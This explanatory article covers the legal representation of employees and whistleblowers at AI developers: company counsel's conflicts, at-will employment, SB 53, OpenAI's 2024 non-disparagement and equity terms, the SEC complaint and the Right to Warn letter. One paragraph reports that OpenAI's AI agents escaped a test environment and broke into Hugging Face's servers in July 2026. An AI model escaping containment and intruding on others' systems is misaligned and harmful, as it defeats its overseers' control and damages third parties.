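# Legal representation of whistleblowers and employees at AI developers

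## What a lawyer for an AI company's employee does

A lawyer for an AI company's employee represents the employee, not the company. The lawyer reads contracts that the client has signed or is about to sign, works out whether the law would protect the client for giving a particular warning, helps the client give it without losing that protection, and brings a claim if the company retaliates. Clients need not be whistleblowers (people who report wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation). Some only want to know what they have agreed to. Most of the companies that build the most capable models have their headquarters in California, so California law comes up most often.

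### The clients

One kind of client has tested a model for dangerous abilities and found an alarming result, but the launch date hasn't changed. She has told nobody outside her team and wants to know whom she may tell. Another has resigned and been offered a separation agreement, a contract in which departing employees usually make promises and give up legal claims against the company in exchange for money or equity. The terms can be severe. Until a public controversy in May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity (shares or share-like units they had already earned), as The Information reported.

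Other employees call a lawyer after the company has fired them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive who lost her job at OpenAI in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Companies and the employees they fire commonly disagree about the reason. When OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, the company cited a breach of trust, while the researchers said it had put corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

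AI companies often hire contractors to attack a model to find its weaknesses, or to evaluate its risks. These contractors may see the same worrying results as employees, but they have much less legal protection.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), founded in Berlin to support insiders at AI companies, distinguishes between people who have already raised a concern and people still deciding whether to. A lawyer can help those still deciding to choose the recipient, wording and timing, but has to work with whatever a client has already said. AIWI therefore urges insiders to get legal guidance before they raise anything, even internally. Its review of 22 cases from AI and large technology companies suggests that people often don't. Six of the cases have named whistleblowers. All six people tried internal channels first, and only half are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks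 the true figure is probably higher. Six people is a tiny sample, and it is biased because a concern that a manager quietly fixed would never have reached a public list.

### Why the company's lawyers cannot advise them

An AI developer's in-house lawyers are the obvious people for an employee to ask. OpenAI runs its whistleblower channels through its legal team, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised as a major conflict of interest because the same team would have to respond on the company's behalf.

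A company lawyer's client is the company, under Rule 1.13 of the professional conduct rules in the State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship*. The lawyer must explain this to an employee whenever the lawyer knows, or reasonably should know, that the company's interests conflict with the employee's. According to the official comment on the rule, the lawyer must ordinarily accept management's decisions, including ones that carry serious risk. A lawyer who knows that somebody in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially must normally take the matter to higher authority, as far as the board if necessary. Even then, the lawyer may not reveal the company's confidences. Because this duty depends on injury to the company, a danger to the public counts only if it is also likely to do the company substantial harm, such as through a lawsuit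 or a fine.

Employees tend to meet company lawyers during an internal investigation, when the lawyers interview staff and begin with a short statement called an Upjohn warning. The name comes from a 1981 Supreme Court case about attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential talks with a lawyer about legal advice out of evidence. The Court made clear that a company's privilege can cover its lawyers' talks with employees well below top management, but it did not say what lawyers should tell those employees first. The warning developed to address that question. In the model wording in the ABA WCCC Working Group's *Upjohn Warnings* (2009), written by an American Bar Association task force, the lawyer says that she represents only the company, that the privilege belongs only to the company, and that the company may pass the conversation to federal or state agencies without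 notifying the employee. The company may have good reason to do so, because prosecutors have rewarded companies that cooperate. Crowell & Moring's *Upjohn Advisory* (2025), a sample script from a large law firm, uses nearly the same words.

An employee interviewed by company counsel is speaking under privilege, but she has no control over who else learns what she says. If she asks whether she needs her own lawyer, the ABA WCCC Working Group advises company counsel to say that they cannot advise her on that, but that she has the right to one. Most company policies allow the employer to discipline or dismiss her for refusing to take part. If she says something false and a government agency later receives the interview, the agency might treat the statement as an offence.

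The warning also asks for secrecy. The privilege covers the questions and answers in the interview, but not the facts the employee knew beforehand. She may still report those facts to law enforcement, although some could be trade secrets, and the working group suggests that she seek legal advice about that. The 2009 wording tells the employee that she may discuss what happened. The 2025 sample does not, so an anxious employee could believe that she may say nothing to anybody.

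Employees who never got the warning often still lack a remedy, according to the New York Law Journal's *A Warning About ‘Upjohn’ Warnings* (2021), which looked at cases where employees challenged the use of what they had told company lawyers.

### What a lawyer of one's own adds

An employee who consults her own lawyer, rather than the company's, holds the attorney-client privilege herself. California's *Evidence Code section 954*, as published by Public.Law, lets the client refuse to disclose a confidential communication with the lawyer and prevent others from disclosing it. Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 951* defines a client as someone who consults a lawyer "for the purpose of retaining the lawyer" or getting legal advice, so the privilege covers a first call even if she hires someone else.

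Many employees fear that calling a lawyer would breach their nondisclosure agreement, the contract not to reveal the company's confidential information. Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* says flatly that talking to a lawyer is not a breach. That seems right as practical reassurance, but it offers little guidance on handing over files. Federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to an attorney only if they are made in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee does better to describe the problem first and leave the documents where they are.

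After that, the work depends on the client's problem. An employment lawyer handles firings, nondisclosure terms and severance. A client who wants to speak to the press may need a lawyer who knows defamation law, and one who has copied files may need an intellectual property lawyer or, in a serious case, a criminal defence lawyer. Tom Devine, the legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support organisation, tells readers of the Tech Worker Handbook to look for "employee lawyers" and avoid "employer lawyers", because both practise employment law. The handbook also suggests asking whether the firm has checked for conflicts of interest. This matters because, under the State Bar of California's rules, a lawyer who once represented the developer may not act against it in the same or a closely related matter unless the developer consents in writing. The restriction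 generally extends to that lawyer's colleagues.

### At-will employment, protected disclosure and retaliation

These lawyers work mostly with exceptions to a harsh default, at-will employment. Under *CA Labor Code § 2922* (Justia, 2024), either side may end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice to the other. Glick (2015) explains in *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy* that the employer may act for no reason at all, or for an arbitrary or irrational one. A developer may therefore dismiss a researcher because her manager is tired of hearing about safety, unless an exception applies. According to Transformer, most OpenAI staff are employed at will, and dismissal could cost them lucrative future payouts as well as a salary.

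Under one exception, judges do not let an employer fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. What counts as such a policy varies by state and by the facts, and *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that even a lawyer often can't predict the answer. Statutes offer more certain protection. They create protected disclosures, which are reports that an employer may not punish someone for making. Retaliation means firing, demoting or otherwise harming someone for a protected disclosure.

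An employer can still fire an employee whose report is legally protected. The employee can usually sue or complain to an agency afterwards, and ask for money or the job back. She also has to connect the punishment to the report, and an employer that may fire people for almost any reason can usually give a different one.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower law is designed for an employee who sees the employer break the law and tells the authorities. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, for example, protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law.

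Much of what frightens people inside AI companies breaks no law. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model even though its tests show that the model, with a little coaxing, can provide extremely effective help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Unless some law forbids the release, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester who takes the result to the government. The tester is not necessarily protected even if the company broke its own rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that releasing a model in violation of the company's safety policy may be clearly risky and still lawful.

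In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues find it unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned a government body. The break-in itself may have been unlawful, but the warning would have concerned something that had not happened yet and that nobody at the company intended.

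Federal law does not fill this gap, because no single federal statute protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry. Workers at food-processing plants and on railways have federal statutes written for their jobs, but as of August 2026 AI researchers had none. Some states, including New York and Illinois, go further than California's general statute and protect reports of danger as such. California narrowed the gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI.

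LawAI notes that a rule protecting every disclosure about advanced AI would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by poaching an employee who had access to them, and could shield someone who published details of a dangerous capability for others to copy. These objections are serious, but they are mainly about who receives the disclosure. They are not a reason to protect a confidential report to a government office only when a law has been broken.

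For now, a lawyer who hears about an alarming test result has good reason to spend much of the first meeting looking for a related legal violation. One option is securities law, since Transformer suggests that existing protections for people who report financial irregularities might cover AI workers who can frame their concerns in those terms.

### Who is speaking, about what, and to whom

Bommasani and colleagues describe whistleblower laws by the people they cover, the topics they cover and the reporting route they require. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* analyzes California's law along similar lines. A lawyer with a new client has to ask who is speaking, about what and to whom. The answers decide almost every case, and getting any of them wrong can defeat an otherwise sound claim.

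In an invented example, Ines is an employee of a mid-sized AI developer in San Francisco who tests models before release. She finds that the next model will explain, with little persuasion, how to tamper with the controls of a town's waterworks. The company's voluntary safety policy calls for delaying the release after such a result. Her managers read her report but keep the planned release date.

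Ines is an employee, so section 1102.5 covers her. Tom runs the same tests but is an independent contractor, and LawAI reads the California statutes as excluding contractors. A court might still be persuaded to treat a contractor as an employee if he works full-time for a single company on a long contract. Tom should get his own legal advice before he adds his name to anything Ines writes.

Ines first describes a danger and a broken promise, neither of which violates a law. SB 53 would help only if the danger met its definition of catastrophic risk and her job put her among the employees it covers. Her lawyer keeps asking questions and learns that a sales director has written to a state agency, a likely buyer, saying that the model passed every safety test. A false statement made to win a public contract may well be illegal, and Ines has seen both the letter and the test result. She does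 not have to prove a violation, only to have reasonable cause to believe there was one.

Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation. It does not cover reports to journalists or to a friend at an outside safety group. Her lawyer would probably have her write to the state attorney general about the letter, and explain that the test result is why she thinks it is false, before she mentions the matter anywhere else. If she posts the result online first, the company can say that it fired her for the post rather than for the report.

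## Nondisclosure, non-disparagement and equity terms

A lawyer needs to read what a client has signed before telling her what she may disclose. Employees of AI developers usually sign a confidentiality agreement and an equity agreement when they join, and often an agreement to arbitrate disputes. Those who leave may receive a separation agreement with further promises. Developers seldom publish these contracts. The best known are the ones OpenAI used until May 2024, because former employees gave them to the news site Vox.

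### What employees sign when they join

OpenAI's confidentiality agreement also assigns the employee's inventions to the company, and it remains in force after the job ends. The release OpenAI gave to departing staff (OpenAI, 2024) reaffirmed that agreement and added a definition of "proprietary information" that included policies, staffing, practices and even philosophies. The employee promised never to disclose such information without written consent from the chief operating officer. The definition is much broader than that of a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A test result that merely embarrassed the company would probably count as proprietary.

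The equity terms are harder to follow because they are spread across several documents. OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company. These had no public market, so staff could turn them into cash only through sales that OpenAI arranged, known as tender offers. Vox reported that the holding company's documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

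The agreement under which staff received their units also required departing employees to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, so even a new employee who read the agreement carefully would have had little reason to expect the release to include a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI.

Arbitration is a private hearing before a paid decision-maker instead of a judge and jury. Under OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement*, an undated form, people agree to arbitration just by submitting a job application. If OpenAI hires them, the agreement also covers later claims about whistleblowing and retaliation. They can still report to government agencies, and the form exempts some claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud.

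### OpenAI's exit papers

In 2024 a departing OpenAI employee with vested units received a letter and a "General Release" of 25 numbered paragraphs. The letter gave her 60 days to sign a release if she wanted to keep the units, but the release expired after seven days. In return for her signature, OpenAI offered only to let her keep what she had already earned.

In paragraph 6, she released every claim against OpenAI that had arisen before she signed, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. She also waived the protection in California's Civil Code that normally keeps people from releasing claims they don't know they have. If she had learned a month later that a manager had blocked her promotion because of a safety complaint, she would probably have had no case. She kept claims that can't legally be waived, such as workers' compensation, and she could still give information to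 state and federal agencies.

Paragraph 14 contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Such a clause forbids criticism of the company even when the criticism is true and based on public facts.

Under paragraph 10 she had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". She could show them to her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser, partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of these people disclosed them. According to Vox's first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging the agreement was a breach. The published version of the agreement is less explicit, though a cautious person might well have read it that way.

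Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI proved that she had broken these promises, it could take back the equity and charge her its legal fees. She could therefore still lose all her units over a critical remark made years after signing. The paragraph also mentions "non-competition" obligations, although the release sets none out and California law voids nearly all such obligations for employees.

When one former employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One man refused and took legal advice, after which OpenAI sent him new documents. These dropped the threat to cancel his units but barred him from future tender offers if he didn't sign, which could have left him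 with units he might never be able to sell. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

A court would probably not have enforced all of these terms. A contract requires an exchange, and OpenAI was offering people equity they already had. *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a forum post, made a similar argument from general contract law, though its author had not seen the contracts or researched California law. OpenAI could have replied that employees agreed to sign a release when they accepted the units. That reply is stronger for a waiver of claims than for a restriction on speech.

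An exit agreement is harder to challenge when the company offers the employee something new for signing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a safety team, says OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth close to $1 million was due to vest, then offered it to him if he signed the exit papers. He refused. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had at least offered him real consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in exchange.

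### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and would not sign the exit paperwork. In a statement that thezvi reprinted, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days. He and his wife decided his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

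On 11 May Kokotajlo disclosed on the forum LessWrong that the equity had made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still bound him, but he had kept the right to criticise the company without using its confidential information.

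Vox published its first report, by Kelsey Piper, on 17 May. Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

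Vox's next report, on 22 May, made it harder to believe that nobody senior had known about the terms. Kwon had signed the letter with the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the relevant passages, but OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how they could have been included without his knowledge.

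OpenAI then promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from it unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. On 23 May it wrote to former employees that, whether or not they had signed the papers, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

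Accounts differ on how many people OpenAI released. Bloomberg News reported that it had released a majority of past employees. beSpacific's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now* excerpts an article in which a spokesperson, soon afterwards, told a journalist that the company had released all of them. AIWI knows of five who have said publicly that the company released them, while more than 500 may have signed. The others may have seen no reason to announce their release. Anyone who signed should still find the company's message to her, or ask for one, before relying on press reports.

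The reversal also left open whether all former employees could sell their equity in tender offers. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. Piper pointed out that OpenAI had not committed to letting people sell if they had refused to sign or had criticised the company.

### The complaint to the SEC

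One or more anonymous whistleblowers took the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments. Their lawyers wrote to its chair on 1 July 2024, urging an investigation. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made the letter public about two weeks later.

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the rule bars companies from impeding people who want to communicate with the SEC about potential securities violations. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can violate the rule. The SEC can also act on an agreement's wording alone. In its first such case, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR over a form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal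 investigations without the legal department's permission, although it knew of nobody the form had actually stopped. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements in which staff gave up whistleblower awards.

The lawyers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The lawyers also objected to the agreements' secrecy and to a waiver of SEC whistleblower awards. Nicodemus (2024) reports a further allegation that employees had to notify the company of their contacts with regulators. According to Legal Dive, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights.

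The exit release that Vox published supports these allegations only in part. Paragraph 5 let a former employee give information to any state or federal agency, which would have helped OpenAI's defence. But the confidentiality paragraph required written consent for any disclosure and did not repeat the exception. The waiver of money is also confusing. One clause waives further recovery "from OpenAI", which would leave an SEC award untouched because the SEC pays it, but another waives "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues claims on the employee's behalf. A researcher reading this without a lawyer could easily conclude that she would get nothing. The complaint also covered agreements that people signed to get hired, which may have been worse.

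According to AIWI, nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any action. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so this doesn't mean it cleared the agreements. Five senators wrote to Altman about the matter in July 2024. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned against restrictive nondisclosure agreements, asked OpenAI for its revised contracts and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, a request that would identify them to the company they wanted to report.

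### The developers' terms since 2024

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. Employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC, and the company promises not to retaliate. AIWI worries that this promise may not be legally binding.

Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements until 2024. In July of that year Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June. He added that people who had signed the terms were free to say so and that Anthropic would not enforce them.

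Other developers have disclosed less. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, rates whether companies have publicly stated that their agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. According to AIWI, as of January 2026 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba scored zero. A zero means the company had disclosed no such protection, so an employee can infer little from it about her own contract. A high score does not cover terms a company negotiates with one person outside its standard form.

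### Labour law and California's limits

Rule 21F-17 helps only with securities violations. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board held in McLaren Macomb that an employer breaks the law merely by offering employees a severance agreement that broadly forbids them to disparage the employer or reveal the agreement's terms. The board's precedents often change when a new administration appoints new members, so a lawyer has to check whether that ruling still holds.

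Supervisors, who include people who use independent judgment to hire, discipline or direct others, have no rights under the Act. The courts have also excluded managers who shape company policy. The head of an evaluation team may therefore have no protection, even though the engineers who report to her do. The Act is also better suited to complaints about work than about products. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes, because the leaflets didn't mention their labour dispute. A researcher who posts that a model is unsafe could lose for the same reason. She would have a stronger case if she and her colleagues were complaining that managers punish safety staff for delaying launches.

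The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 bars courts from enforcing nondisclosure and non-disparagement clauses only in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, and only if the person signed before the dispute arose. It does not cover warnings about an AI model.

California's Government Code goes further and bars employers from using a separation agreement to stop a worker from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that limits what she may disclose about working conditions must include a sentence saying that she may still disclose such acts. OpenAI's paragraph 14 had no such sentence. The employer must also tell her that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven days would normally just meet that minimum, but not in a week with a public holiday. California's Labor Code separately bars employers from requiring staff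 to keep quiet about working conditions.

Most of these rules still leave out dangers that break no law, but SB 53 covers some of them. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They also may not enter into a contract that blocks reports protected by section 1102.5.

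The permitted recipients of disclosures are the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so a developer can still forbid a covered employee to tell a newspaper. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition doesn't mention former employees, which leaves room to argue over whether employees keep this right after they leave.

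### One clause, worked through

Suppose Ines resigns after finding that her employer's model would help someone tamper with a waterworks. The company offers her additional shares if she signs a clause modelled on OpenAI's paragraph 14. She would promise not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about the company to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. The clause does not affect rights she cannot legally waive. It also lets her obey a law or court order if she discloses no more than it requires and promptly notifies human resources of the order.

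The shares are new, so the company has given something in return for her promise, and much of that promise is probably valid. If she tells an interviewer that her managers were incompetent, the company could hold her to the clause even if she is right. It could probably also stop her from giving the waterworks result to a newspaper. The release of the model broke no law, SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press, and labour law is unlikely to protect criticism of a product. Her confidentiality agreement would cover the result anyway.

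The company cannot stop Ines from telling the attorney general about the sales director's false letter, reporting a securities violation to the SEC, testifying truthfully under a subpoena, or disclosing harassment and other unlawful acts at work. If she did not supervise anyone, she may also discuss working conditions with her colleagues. The exception for rights that cannot be waived formally covers all of this, but Ines would need a lawyer to tell her what those rights are.

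Her lawyer would first ask the company to delete the clause, and could point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped theirs from their standard papers. If the company refused, the lawyer might ask it to:

- limit the ban to statements that Ines knows are false, or at least exempt concerns about the risks of its technology
- state that she may contact any government agency without permission or notice, and add the sentence that California requires
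- end the restriction after a year and let her show the agreement to anyone
- give up any right to take back her shares, and claim only losses it can prove
- promise her the same access to share sales as other former employees

In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clauses were mutual. An employee who had negotiated a mutual clause, which may seem like a fair compromise, could therefore have stayed bound longer than one who had accepted a one-sided clause.

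### Why unenforceable clauses still silence people

An employee can rarely be certain that a clause is void unless she breaks it and wins the resulting dispute. Under OpenAI's release, the loser would have to pay the winner's legal fees. A former employee who criticized the company would therefore have risked her equity and a large legal bill. OpenAI might not have needed to sue, because it could exclude her from the next share sale.

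The company risked little by demanding too much, because paragraph 18 kept the other terms in force if a court found one illegal.

Because the terms were secret, people who had signed could not easily compare notes or learn that someone else had refused. One former employee wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post, that according to recent legal advice, received long after signing, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. When signing, this person had assumed that OpenAI could not intend to sue anyone for saying something true and reasonable, but people who took the terms more literally had more reason to stay silent.

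SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order against a contract that blocks protected reports. The court must consider the harm to the employee who sued and the chilling effect on other covered employees.

### The employer's case for secrecy

AI developers have secrets worth protecting, and an engineer can carry code or training methods to a rival. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff to obtain such secrets. A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had pointed to eight departures but no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). If such suits are hard to win, companies have more reason to want clear promises from their employees. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower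 protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets.

Leaks can also endanger the public. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made this argument against "Right to Warn", an open letter of June 2024 in which current and former AI company employees asked for more freedom to raise risks. He objected that safety staff would be able to disclose confidential material on their own judgment, which he thought could be "outright dangerous". The signatories had asked for this only where other processes had failed or did not exist. Achiam also argued that AI companies had let staff worry about AI in public because they could trust them to keep secrets. This concern is reasonable, because a company that expects leaks may withhold alarming test results from more people, including some who could have acted on them.

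Confidentiality can also give an employer a reason, or a pretext, for firing a critic. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The case for non-disparagement clauses is weaker. A company that pays to settle a dispute can reasonably want peace, and so can the employee. But the clauses aren't needed to protect trade secrets or dangerous details, which the confidentiality agreement already covers. Achiam himself wrote that it would have been "perfectly sufficient" for the letter's signatories to ask for freedom to discuss risk without revealing confidential material. OpenAI's exit papers had forbidden such discussion if it was critical enough to hurt the company's reputation.

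## The pro bono representation of former OpenAI employees

After Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, Lawrence Lessig, a professor at Harvard Law School, offered to represent former employees pro bono. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit papers, accepted. When other former employees contacted Kokotajlo, he recommended Lessig to those who felt as he did.

Lessig had founded Creative Commons, which promotes public access to copyrighted work, and had represented Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook. In June 2024 he told Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, that he had 15 clients, all former OpenAI employees. A week earlier, the number was ten.

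### What the clients wanted

The clients wanted to talk publicly about AI risks they thought companies were neglecting, without fearing a lawsuit from OpenAI. Lessig said he was looking at "every legal option", including suing the company and seeking new legislation. He would not tell the interviewer what he had advised, or how much risk Kokotajlo was taking by speaking out.

He was more open about the equity, arguing that California law treats vested options as wages, so a company can't make a departing employee promise silence to keep them. OpenAI might have answered that its units were not ordinary options.

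Even if Lessig was right about the equity, his clients were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed when they joined OpenAI. Kokotajlo said on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that this made it "tricky" to explain what was going wrong at the company. When one of the hosts told him that his warnings weren't connecting with ordinary people, he replied that public information was enough to show the danger. That may be true, but he could not use what he had learned in the job he was hired for, forecasting the future of AI.

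### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to commit to four principles. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

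Nanda wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed partly to make clear that the letter was not only about OpenAI.

According to AIWI, the Associated Press described Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, as co-organisers. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) explains that Lessig represented some of the signatories, so his 15 clients overlapped with the 13 signatories. It isn't publicly known how much of the letter he wrote.

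### The four principles as contract terms

The signatories' public appeal asked companies for promises. A lawyer would want to know how well each promise would protect an employee who relied on it.

Under the first principle, a company would not "enter into or enforce" any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Enforce" and "hindering" are good choices, because the first covers contracts that people have already signed and the second is broad enough to include shutting a critic out of a share sale. But the letter does not define "risk-related". If a former employee accused the chief executive of lying about exit papers, the company might argue that this had nothing to do with risk. The principle also protects only vested benefits, so it would not have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says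 OpenAI fired him shortly before his equity was due to vest.

The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline the company had opened in April 2024. A company hotline would satisfy the principle only if it also gave employees a route to regulators and outside experts. Even then, anonymity is difficult in small teams. If Ines, the tester in the invented waterworks example, is one of four people who ran the test, her managers could guess who reported it.

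Part of the third principle is vague, since no court could easily decide whether a company "supports a culture of open criticism". The useful part would require the company to let current and former staff raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected". That exception is much narrower than OpenAI's definition of proprietary information, which included even policies and staffing. But the company could still call Ines's test result a trade secret, and the signatories did not say who would settle the disagreement.

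The fourth and most contentious principle would commit a company not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". Under it, employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but until then they should "retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

Ines's managers have read her report and kept the release date. Her lawyer would find it unclear whether that counts as a failed process or merely as a decision she dislikes. If the company has no anonymous process, the last sentence lets her report her "concerns" publicly, but it does not repeat the words "confidential information". She and the company could therefore reasonably disagree about whether it covers the test result. The signatories also accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily,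 but did not make this a condition of protection.

thezvi thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial but that the fourth was "asking a lot". He suggested that in a true emergency an employee might have to break the rules and take the consequences, though he hoped for something better. The trouble with relying on this is that few people will risk their savings and career on their own judgment that the emergency is real. Companies have a real difficulty too, since a promise not to punish disclosure is hard to take back once the information is public. The dispute over OpenAI's October 2026 firings, which the company attributes to mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR, shows how little agreement there still is.

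A company could endorse all four principles in a press release and still leave its employees with nothing they could clearly enforce. A lawyer would ask for the promises to be written into the employment contract, with definitions of "risk-related", "adequate" and "failed", a deadline for the company's response and a neutral person to resolve disputes. Held's statement contained no such commitment. She said OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

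### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

In April 2025, Lessig went to court for twelve former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Musk, who helped found the company, accused it and Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission. OpenAI was then planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under the plan, the nonprofit would keep shares but give up control.

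Lessig asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that he had served as local counsel on the brief. Four of the twelve former employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter under their own names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright.

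The twelve argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit*. They relied in particular on a promise in the company's charter to stop competing with another safety-focused project and start helping it build artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). They wrote that shareholders in control of the company would want it to keep competing instead, and might cut corners on safety to catch up. They also argued that the conversion would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", as NBC San Diego reported.

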